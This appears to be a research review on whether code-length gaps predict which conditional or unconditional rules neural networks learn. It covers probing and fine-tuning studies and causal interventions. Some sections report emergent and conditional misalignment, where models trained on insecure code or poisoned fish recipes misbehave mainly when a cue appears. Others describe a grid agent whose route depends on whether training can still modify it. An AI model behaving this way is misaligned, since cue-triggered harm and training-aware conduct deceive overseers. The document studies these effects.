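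This is a prediction rather than an association found afterwards, because the number of bits needed to learn each rule was measured on separate data and the calculation has no free parameter to fit to the observed switches. But the correlation is weak evidence for the exact formula. A simpler hypothesis is that a network uses whichever rule would currently give the lower loss, regardless of how many bits that rule took to learn.

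The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits to learn and then 0.61 bits per label, the minimum when 15% of the labels are flipped. The switching rule takes 1 bit per label for the first 5,000 labels and almost nothing afterwards. It has the lower loss from label 5,000, but its cumulative code is shorter only from about label 6,560. If a different bank size changes the first of these two points, the second changes linearly with it, so any set of observed switches would have the same correlation with both predictions.

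The distance between the observed switches and the predicted values distinguishes the two hypotheses. Marty and colleagues describe their points as close to the line where observed and predicted values are equal, which favours the cumulative version, but they do not measure the distance or test the simpler hypothesis.

The experiment is also limited as a test of conditional functions. The networks are small and start from pixels instead of frozen representations, so each learning cost includes the cost of learning to recognise digits or watermarks. The candidate rules use separate features, so the difference in their learning costs does not isolate the cost of switching. Features in real tasks also overlap and interact.

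### Features that are readable before training

Measuring how hard functions are to learn requires training many networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tried a predictor that takes less compute, the accuracy with which a linear probe can read a feature from the upper layers of an untrained network. They tested two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of shapes with different colours and textures. Colour was the easiest to read from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

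They then trained networks on data in which two features always predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. The less clearly represented feature was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training. Both orderings match the ranking in the untrained networks, but with only two pairs of features, guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The second architecture is also not an independent check if the same features are easy for both networks for the same reasons.

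Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment with exclusive-or, the function a learner needs to flip labels under a condition. Half of each 32-bit input carried an easy feature that a linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature that requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. After training on 256 examples, a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

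The easy feature is right 80% of the time and leaves 0.722 bits per label. The hard feature, the exclusive-or, is right 90% of the time and leaves 0.469, so it saves at most 65 bits over 256 labels. Marty and colleagues' formula predicts the observed preference if the exclusive-or takes over 65 more bits to learn than the easy feature. That seems plausible, but Hermann and Lampinen measured decoding accuracy, not code length, so their result is compatible with the formula but does not test it.

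### Which feature a fine-tuned language model uses

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether code length predicts a model's use of a feature better than a probe's ability to read that feature does. They started from BERT, which, after fine-tuning on MNLI, tends to conclude that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because both sentences contain the same words. Yet a probe can read who followed whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy, so being able to read a feature is evidently not enough to predict that a model will use it.

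Each of Lovering and colleagues' data sets has a target feature, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. Some training examples contain the spurious feature without the target, and more of these examples give the model more evidence that the spurious feature is unreliable. Lovering and colleagues asked how much of this evidence a model needs before it uses the target feature.

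The first experiment used a small recurrent network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, with a code length of about 400 bits. When the target was the presence of the number 1 (290 bits), the network learned to use it even when only 0.1% of examples served as evidence. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of examples served as evidence. That target had a code length of 398,000 bits, almost twice that of the uniform code, because the networks trained on the first few blocks overfitted badly.

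In the main experiment, models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. The target features were subject-verb agreement, the correct use of words such as "any" and "ever", and correct gaps in clauses like "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, tense and particular words. Combining these gave 20 pairs. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each pair, varying the share of examples with only the spurious feature from 0 to 50%. They recorded the smallest share at which each model solved the task almost perfectly, with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.99.

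The table gives the rank correlations between that share and four quantities based on code length. The GloVe model is a recurrent network that takes fixed word vectors as input, and the other four models are pretrained transformers.

| Model | Code length of target | Code length of spurious feature | Ratio, spurious to target | Difference, spurious minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
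| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A negative correlation in the last two columns means that models need less evidence when the target is easier to learn relative to the spurious feature. When the target had a much shorter code than the spurious feature, the models used the target even if the two features always occurred together in training. The last column is the most relevant here because, like a code-length gap, it is a difference in bits. For T5, this difference predicts much better than either code length alone. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's code length predicts as well by itself, so measuring the target's adds almost nothing.

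These correlations are weaker evidence than 20 pairs might suggest, because the pairs come from only three grammatical constructions (nine, seven and four pairs) and those from the same construction share much of their difficulty. When Lovering and colleagues used a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation for the ratio was between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four transformers but 0.02 for the GloVe model, which could learn the target in isolation in only 11 of the 20 cases.

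Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability, their term for how easily a model can detect a feature, causes the model to use that feature. They propose to test this by giving a model extra training that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the fine-tuned model uses it more.

They trained all of a model's weights when measuring each feature, so their code lengths describe learning by the whole model rather than a frozen representation. The experiment shows that how quickly a model learns each of two features on its own predicts which one it uses when they compete. A probe on frozen activations might predict this less well, since fine-tuning can change the representation.

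Lovering and colleagues measured code length before fine-tuning on the task. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a later paper on text retrieval, cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in two tasks.

But code length can fail to predict which features a trained model uses. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied linear probes and the online code to models trained with methods meant to stop them relying on shortcuts such as negation words. If those methods make the shortcut easier to extract, as they do according to the title, then a short code after training is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

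### Reinforcement learning and the choice of condition

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* adapted this design to a model that learns from rewards. GPT-2 continues the beginning of a film review. It earns a reward for a positive continuation if the prompt has the target feature and for a negative one otherwise. The rewarded behaviour is a conditional function, and the code lengths measure how hard each possible condition is to detect. In one task, the target feature is a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature is the word "review" after the rating.

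In one set of runs, the two features always occurred together in training, so the rewards did not distinguish them. The fine-tuned models then received prompts with only one of the features. Their average reward was higher in tasks where the target feature had a short code relative to the spurious one, which suggests that they had learned the easier condition.

Adding prompts with only the spurious feature to the training data also helped, and models needed more of them when the target was harder to detect. When the spurious feature's code was 0.65 times as long as the target's, models earned a high reward on these prompts if 1% of the training data consisted of them. At a ratio of 0.57 models needed 5%, and at 0.19 they needed 50%. In the three tasks where the target had the shorter code, models did well without any such prompts.

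The results were less clear for prompts that had only the target feature, which never occurred in training. In most tasks with a hard target, the models did not learn to respond to the target when it appeared alone, regardless of the amount of evidence. The paper suggests that they may have learned a separate response to each of the three types of training prompt. Such a policy has more branches than the intended one but fits the rewards equally well.

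In one task, the model may have learned an unconditional function. The target feature was an even number of spaces near the beginning of the prompt, which had a code length of 907 bits, compared with 171 for the spurious feature. When half the training prompts had only the spurious feature, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. According to the paper, the model may have learned to write negative continuations for every prompt. Only a quarter of the prompts called for a positive continuation, so always writing a negative one was right three times out of four. One would expect this if the condition was too hard to learn for the reward it brought, although reinforcement learning may also have failed to find a good policy for other reasons.

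The researchers claim statistically significant correlations but give no coefficients. They used only six sentiment tasks, plus four in which toxicity replaces sentiment. The two sentiment tasks with the most extreme ratios each contain a feature designed to be practically undetectable, and these extremes probably account for much of the trend. The researchers also excluded runs that earned low rewards on prompts with neither feature. For a larger version of GPT-2, they reused the code lengths from the smaller one. The results support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to calculate how many bits of difference change a model's behaviour.

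Code length can also measure which rule a network has learned after training, instead of predicting it. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) does this for sequence-to-sequence networks. For each candidate rule, it computes the code length of the outputs the rule would give on held-out inputs, after encoding the training outputs. If all the held-out outputs form a single block, this code length is the trained network's cross-entropy on them, so the rule with the shorter code is closer to how the network already behaves. A test of whether code length predicts what networks learn can use this measure to identify the learned rule, but not also as the independent prediction.

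### Narrow and broad misbehaviour in language models

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked to, can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Broad misbehaviour resembles an unconditional function, whereas misbehaviour limited to situations like those in the training data resembles a conditional one.

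Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several ways of preventing broad misalignment leave a conditional version in place. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish or seafood. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and versions of the same questions set at sea.

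In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the answer as a Python string, to match the format of the training data. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
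|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
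| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Code length helps explain why including ordinary conversations in the training data affects what models learn. If all the training data are insecure code, "behave badly" and "behave badly when writing code" fit every example equally well. Ordinary conversations distinguish the two functions because a model that behaved badly everywhere would give the helpful answers a low probability, so encoding them would take many more bits. Even with 10% ordinary conversations, the models misbehaved mainly when the cue was present.

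The fish recipes show a limit of such an explanation. If 20% of the recipes are poisonous, a model that ignores the type of dish needs 0.72 bits per recipe to encode whether it is poisonous, and one that has learned the condition needs almost none. This difference strongly favors learning some condition. But "poison fish dishes" and "behave badly whenever the sea comes up" give the same answers on every training recipe, so the code length of the training data can't be used to predict which one the model will learn. Predicting that would require something like Marty and colleagues' method, with separate data for measuring how hard each rule is to learn.

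These experiments measure rates of misaligned answers and include no prequential code lengths. Dubiński and colleagues came closest when they trained two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, on five levels of data, ranging from text close to what the model would write to text further from it. Conditional misalignment increased with the data's negative log-likelihood, which is its code length under a model that is not updated during encoding. The comparison did not include matching unconditional data, so it does not show how many bits a condition adds. Text that is less likely under a model may also differ in other ways that affect what the model learns.

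Small differences between data sets can have large effects in this area. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on only a few well-behaved examples. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Anyone who computes a code-length gap on such data would also need to match lengths, because a longer response usually takes more bits to encode, whatever behaviour it contains.

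## What a difference in bits establishes

In the film review example, sentiment labels that are flipped for sequels take 840 bits, and plain sentiment labels take 500. A reader could draw at least five conclusions from this 340-bit gap. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the premise each one adds.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| 1. This learner needs fewer bits for the unconditional labels, from this representation and at this sample size | The runs are typical of other data orders, seeds and samples |
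| 2. The representation makes the condition, or its combination with the rule, easy to extract (small gap) or hard to extract (large gap) | The size of the gap reflects the representation, and not the limits of the probe, the class balance or an unintended cue |
| 3. The conditional function has a longer description | Both codes exceed the shortest description by about the same amount, and the ranking is the same in every reasonable language |
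| 4. Training would be less likely to produce the conditional function | Training favours functions with shorter codes, and the measurement used the network and the learner that training will use |
| 5. The network itself computes or pursues the function with the shorter code | The network uses what the probe can read |

### Fewer bits for one learner

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* treats a measured code length as an estimate of an expected value, so even the weakest conclusion from a difference in bits can be wrong.

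Suppose the two label sets are equally hard to learn, and each code length varies between random orders with a standard deviation of 20 bits. If a researcher runs each set once, in separate orders, the difference between the two code lengths has a standard deviation of 28 bits. About a third of such experiments would show a gap of more than 28 bits, although the true gap is zero.

With enough runs the conclusion is safe, but only for the sample size and learner tested. Changing either can reverse the sign of the gap, as earlier examples showed.

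### A condition that is easy to extract

A gap of only 15 bits would show that the representation makes sequels easy to recognise only if the probe learned the conditional labels and used the intended condition to learn them. The final test loss can confirm that the probe learned the labels, but not which condition it used.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. If most sequels have a number in the title, for example, a short code may show only that the representation makes numbers easy to extract. Testing on reviews of films like *Apollo 13*, which has a number in its title but isn't a sequel, would help distinguish the two.

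The survey also warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the representation contains no relevant information. This matters less for a prequential code, because the probe predicts each label before training on it. Memorised noise shortens the code only if the same or very similar inputs recur, which can happen when the data contain many reviews of the same film.

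A large gap is also ambiguous, because the condition may have been hard for the probe to find, or hard to combine with the sentiment once found. Encoding the labels again with the condition supplied, as described earlier, helps distinguish these cases.

### A longer description

The next conclusion is about the function itself and not about any learner. Let K be the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels when given the inputs. As the background section explained, the code length plus the length of a program that describes the learner is an upper bound on K, and the added length cancels when both label sets use the same learner. If s is the amount by which this bound exceeds K, then

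gap = [K(conditional) − K(unconditional)] + [s(conditional) − s(unconditional)].

The first bracket is the difference in description length that we want. The second depends on how inefficiently the learner encodes each set and can be positive or negative.

The gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference in description length. If we know only that one length is at most 840 bits and the other at most 500 (ignoring the description of the learner), the first minus the second could be anywhere from −500 to 840 bits.

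The difference in prequential code length can even have the opposite sign from the difference in shortest program length. Suppose g labels 1,024 reviews with the output of a pseudorandom generator whose 128-bit key the learner does not know. The condition sets the label to 1 for sequels, which make up half of the reviews. The learner can't predict g, so the unconditional labels take 1,024 bits. It soon learns that sequels are always labeled 1, so the conditional labels take 512 bits for the other films and perhaps 20 for learning the condition, a difference of −492 bits. But the shortest program for the unconditional labels contains only the generator and its key, whereas the shortest program for the conditional labels must also specify the condition. If the condition is one of 1,000 equally likely properties, this adds about 10 bits, plus a few for setting the label to 1.

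A better learner would reduce the excess s, but nobody can confirm in general that a code is close to the minimum. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any formal system, there is a number of bits above which the system contains no proof that a particular string needs a program that long. This number is often no more than a few thousand. Proving that no shorter description exists is much harder than proving that a short one does, which only requires producing it.

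### The choice of language

K also depends on the programming language. As Finzi and colleagues explain, a string's shortest programs in two universal languages differ in length by at most a constant C. C depends on the languages but not on the string, because a program in one language can run in the other with a fixed translator in front of it. Changing the language can therefore change the difference between two description lengths by up to 2C.

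The constant hardly matters for strings with very long descriptions, but the description of a fixed rule doesn't grow with the data. If the receiver has the inputs, the same program that computes g and c can produce a thousand labels or a million. A condition may add only tens of bits, while a translator between two ordinary programming languages may take thousands.

Even a small constant can reverse the ranking. Suppose one language has symbols for g (the review is positive), c (the film is a sequel) and exclusive-or. Another has d in place of g, where d is 1 when g and c differ. Each symbol takes 10 bits.

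| Labels | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | g: 10 bits | d xor c: 30 bits |
| Conditional (flipped for sequels) | g xor c: 30 bits | d: 10 bits |
| Difference | +20 bits | −20 bits |

In the second language, the sentiment labels are the ones that seem to contain a condition. The invariance constant gives no reason to prefer g to d, even if we find g more natural. In practice, specifying a learner and representation settles the choice, since the network may make g much easier to read than d. The resulting claim is about that learner and representation, not the function in general.

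### What regret bounds

Regret is the code length minus the final model's loss on its training labels. It might seem closer to a description length than the code length itself is, because it leaves out many of the bits that encode unpredictable labels. Yang and colleagues prove which description's length regret bounds.

They fix the inputs X and let the labels Y vary according to a distribution P(Y | X). Training on X and Y produces the parameters θ. Their theorem is

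E[regret] ≥ I(Y; θ | X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)],

where Q is the probability distribution that the prequential code assigns to whole label sequences. The last term is the expected number of extra bits the prequential code uses compared with an ideal code for P, and it is never negative.

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the labels and the parameters, given the inputs. Yang and colleagues write it as H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) and interpret it as the description length of the parameters. Sending θ to someone who has only the inputs takes H(θ | X) bits. Some of those bits describe random choices during training, such as the order of the batches. These H(θ | X, Y) bits can carry another message that the receiver can recover, so they don't count toward the description length. If the random seed is fixed, H(θ | X, Y) is zero and the description length is H(θ | X).

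The theorem needs the condition

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

The left side is the probability that the trained network assigns to its training labels. The right side is the probability that an ideal observer would assign to them after learning the inputs, the parameters, the label distribution and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different label sequences lead to the same parameters. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that the parameters almost identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

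### Why the theorem does not price a condition

A designer who computes labels from g and c creates labels without noise. The inputs then determine the labels completely, so H(Y | X) = 0. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, which gives

0 ≤ I(Y; θ | X) ≤ H(Y | X) = 0.

The parameter term is zero for both label sets, however complicated the condition is, because the theorem measures the description for someone who already knows P(Y | X). In the noise-free case, knowing P(Y | X) means knowing the labelling rule.

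The rest of the inequality becomes trivial because P puts all its probability on a single label sequence y. The KL term is then −log₂ Q(y | x), the entire prequential code length, and the theorem reduces to the claim that the expected regret is at least the expected code length. Regret is the code length minus the final training loss, so this can be true only if that loss is zero. The theorem's condition also requires zero loss. The ideal observer can compute the labels and gives them a probability of 1, so the network must do so too, but a softmax output never quite reaches 1.

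Adding label noise makes the parameter term positive but doesn't make it useful for this purpose. If a random 5% of 1,600 binary labels are wrong, the term can be as large as 458 bits. But it then measures how much information the parameters retain about the errors, and the maximum is the same for conditional and unconditional labels.

The parameter term could reflect the condition if the rule were chosen at random. Suppose a designer draws the condition from 1,000 equally likely properties before computing the labels. H(Y | X) and the parameter term are then each at most 9.97 bits. This limit depends on the designer's list of properties, so a longer list could raise it even if the network stayed the same.

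Yang and colleagues can't check the condition, so they test one of its consequences, that regret should correlate with the difference between training and test performance. The correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier was the same for classification error as for loss. A previous estimate of the information in the parameters had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error. Results on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong, except for the underfitted networks with negative regret.

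These correlations do not test whether regret can rank functions, because all the networks on each data set learned the same classification task and differed only in size and training settings.

### Estimating the bits in a model

Finzi and colleagues use the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a model has learned from its data. They start from an identity for shortest programs, which holds up to small terms:

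K(model) = K(data and model) − K(data given the model).

They estimate the first term on the right by the prequential code length, because the receiver ends up with both the data and the final model. They estimate the second term by the final model's total loss on the data.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate "not rigorous" for two reasons. First, the two code lengths are only upper bounds on the terms on the right, so their difference is not an upper bound on K(model). The code-length gap has the same problem. Second, the identity places no limit on running time. Even if both terms were exact, it would show only that a program of the estimated length exists, and this program might take far longer to run than the original training. That matters to them because they define structure relative to an observer with limited computing power.

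Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that the subtraction provides no way to compress a model and decompress it again. Their alternative is an actual code for a model, and it uses two of them, a teacher and a student:

1. Alice has a teacher, usually a model that she is training on the real data. Bob never receives it.
2. Alice and Bob have identical copies of the student and the same random numbers. From these, each can generate the same list of possible training batches, drawn from the student's own predictions.
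3. Alice picks a batch from the list, using a selection rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. She sends Bob only its position in the list.
4. Both train their student on that batch and repeat the procedure with the updated student.

The papers mostly apply this to models that generate text or images, but Finzi and colleagues also measure the structure in outputs when the inputs are known. Here, the student would propose labels for film reviews that Bob already has.

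Suppose the student gives a review a 50% chance of the label 1, and the teacher gives it 90%. A simple selection rule accepts every 1 the student proposes and one in nine of its 0s. As a result, 90% of the accepted labels are 1s, which matches the teacher's distribution.

With an efficient selection rule, each message takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is 0.53 bits for this label. The prequential code would take 1 bit, because it has to transmit the actual label. Once the student also predicts 90%, the teacher adds no information and the KL term is zero, but a prequential code would still take 0.47 bits per label on average. Bob ends up with a student that resembles the teacher, but he can't recover the original labels.

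Each message also has an overhead of at most 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, so sending labels one at a time would be wasteful. For the batch of 1,000 labels above, the message takes about 531 bits plus at most 23 bits of overhead.

To compute the requential code length, one only has to train the student on samples from the teacher and add up the bounds on the message lengths, without sending any messages. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training if both models are the same size, or 1.33 times if checkpoints of the teacher already exist. Finzi and colleagues found requential coding 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding in practice. On their data sets, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlated well, particularly among similar data sets. They recommend the prequential estimate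 for rough rankings but warn that good agreement is not guaranteed.

Requential coding would be useful for conditional labels if one set of labels is noisier than the other, because its code length excludes the bits needed to transmit the noise. As with prequential coding, a difference between two code lengths still doesn't justify the claim that the conditional function has a longer description. Each requential code length is an upper bound on the description length of one particular student, and a shorter description of the same function may exist.

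### What training would produce

Predicting that training will avoid the conditional function requires evidence that training favours shorter codes. The coloured-digit experiment provides some, since its networks switched rules roughly where the code lengths crossed. But the difference in code length does not convert directly into odds, because the two codes describe different sets of labels, not two explanations of the same data.

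The prediction also fails if the conditional function fits the training data better. Suppose the training labels are flipped for sequels, which make up 10% of the reviews, and learning the condition takes 340 extra bits. A network that ignores the condition needs at least 0.469 bits per label. After about 725 labels, those bits add up to more than 340, and the conditional function has the shorter total code. A gap can therefore indicate which function training is more likely to produce only if both functions fit the training data about equally well, or if the calculation includes the difference in fit.

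Measuring the code-length gap on a network that has already learned the condition is an even more serious error. Suppose every sequel in the fine-tuning data has a past-tense review and every other film has a present-tense one. The network could learn to flip its answer for sequels or for the past tense. A researcher then measures the gap for each condition on separate reviews, in which sequels and the past tense do not coincide.

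| Condition | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The film is a sequel | 400 bits | 15 bits |
| The review is in the past tense | 250 bits | 240 bits |

These hypothetical results come from a network that learned to flip its answer for sequels. After fine-tuning, sequels have by far the smaller gap, but only because the network learned that condition. If it had learned to respond to the past tense instead, that condition would probably have had the smaller gap. A measurement after training tends to favour whichever function the network learned, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The measurement before fine-tuning could have been wrong, and in this example it was, because it favoured the past tense.

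Earlier training can greatly change how many bits a model needs to learn a function. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews experiments in which researchers taught language models a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced the task's information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100.

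A prediction should therefore use the checkpoint from which training will start. That checkpoint may already represent the condition because of pretraining, but this doesn't make the prediction circular, since the upcoming training will have the same advantage. Measuring the gap at several checkpoints during training can also help, because it may be useful as an early warning if it shrinks well before the network's behaviour becomes conditional. If both change at the same time, measuring the gap adds little to observing the behaviour.

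The learner should match the planned training too. If that training will change every weight, fine-tuning the whole network is a better test than training a probe on a frozen layer. One copy of the checkpoint is fine-tuned on the conditional labels and another on the unconditional ones, using the planned optimizer and settings and encoding each batch before training on it. If the planned training is reinforcement learning, this test is still only a substitute, because the network will learn from rewards and not from labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* covers only supervised fine-tuning and leaves reinforcement learning for later work.

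### What the network itself uses

A short code for conditional labels does not show that the network computes the conditional function. The code length depends only on the labels, the learner and the representation, which comes from one layer. If someone replaced all the later layers with a single one that outputs 1 for every review, both code lengths would stay the same, but the network's output would no longer distinguish sequels from other films, or positive reviews from negative ones. A long code also does not show that the network fails to compute the function. In some cases in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a model performed a task that no decoder could read from its activations.

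Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much the features that a probe reads overlap with those that affect a model's behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into 16,384 features, then ranked the features both by how closely they aligned with a linear probe for truth and by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

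Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for their estimated effect on the answer changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison favours the first set, because its features were chosen partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). Still, many of the features that mattered most to the probe had little effect on the model's answers.

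### Testing use by intervention

A common test is to remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a 2021 version in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a feature, removed them from the representation, and measured how much worse the model performed. Tiwari and colleagues cite later work which adds that the intervention should remove the targeted property completely and leave unrelated information alone.

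For a conditional function, exchanging the condition is more informative than removing it, because the function predicts exactly how each answer should change. In the film example, the test would go as follows:

1. Take a review of a film that is not a sequel and a review of a sequel, and run the network on both.
2. In the activations for the first review, replace the part that encodes the condition with the corresponding part from the second. Leave everything else unchanged and let the network finish its calculation.
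3. Check whether the answer flips. A positive review should change from 1 to 0, and a negative one from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the exchange in the other direction, which should undo the flip for sequels.
5. Repeat the test with random directions, and with the direction for an unrelated property, making changes of the same size.

Testing both positive and negative reviews is essential. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" but only four changed from "False" to "True". The features clearly affected the output, but removing them mostly pushed it towards "False". A similar push towards 0 in the film example would change the network's answers for many positive reviews and few negative ones, and would not show that the network flips its answer for sequels.

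The direction for the exchange should not come from an arbitrary probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares could decode a variable along directions that did not work for interventions, even when a small transformer's training data were exhaustive. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, worked much better when the researchers chose the penalty's size by how well the interventions succeeded. The resulting directions were close to those from Distributed Alignment Search, which optimises the direction for its effect under intervention. Researchers who choose the direction this way should test it on new reviews, because the search could exploit chance patterns.

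A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which a probe could read spatial information. Changing a single direction affected Chameleon-7B's behaviour as intended, but in one pathway of BAGEL, changing either a single direction or a larger set had no selective effect. The paper attributes this to the spatial information being entangled with the model's general abilities. So if exchanging a single "sequel" direction changes nothing, the network may still use the condition in a form that spans several directions or layers.

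Success would show that the network's answers depend on the condition in the way the conditional function requires. The claim that the network pursues a conditional goal is stronger. The grid agent of Hubinger and colleagues, described in the background section, goes to different corners at different times because of a single fixed goal. Changing its information about whether training could still modify it would change its route, as it would if its goal were conditional. Distinguishing the two would require situations in which the fixed goal and the conditional goal call for different actions, created, for example, by changing which route best serves the fixed goal.

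### A model sentence

A report on the hypothetical film reviews could state its result like this:

We trained a two-layer probe to predict sentiment labels for 1,600 reviews from layer-12 representations taken before fine-tuning, retraining it from scratch after 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. Encoding the original labels took 500 bits. Encoding them with the labels flipped for sequels, which made up 10% of the reviews, took 840 bits, a difference of 340 bits (95% interval ± 7 over five orders of the same reviews). The final test loss was 0.18 bits per label for the original labels and 0.28 for the flipped version. We did not test whether the network uses the sequel condition.
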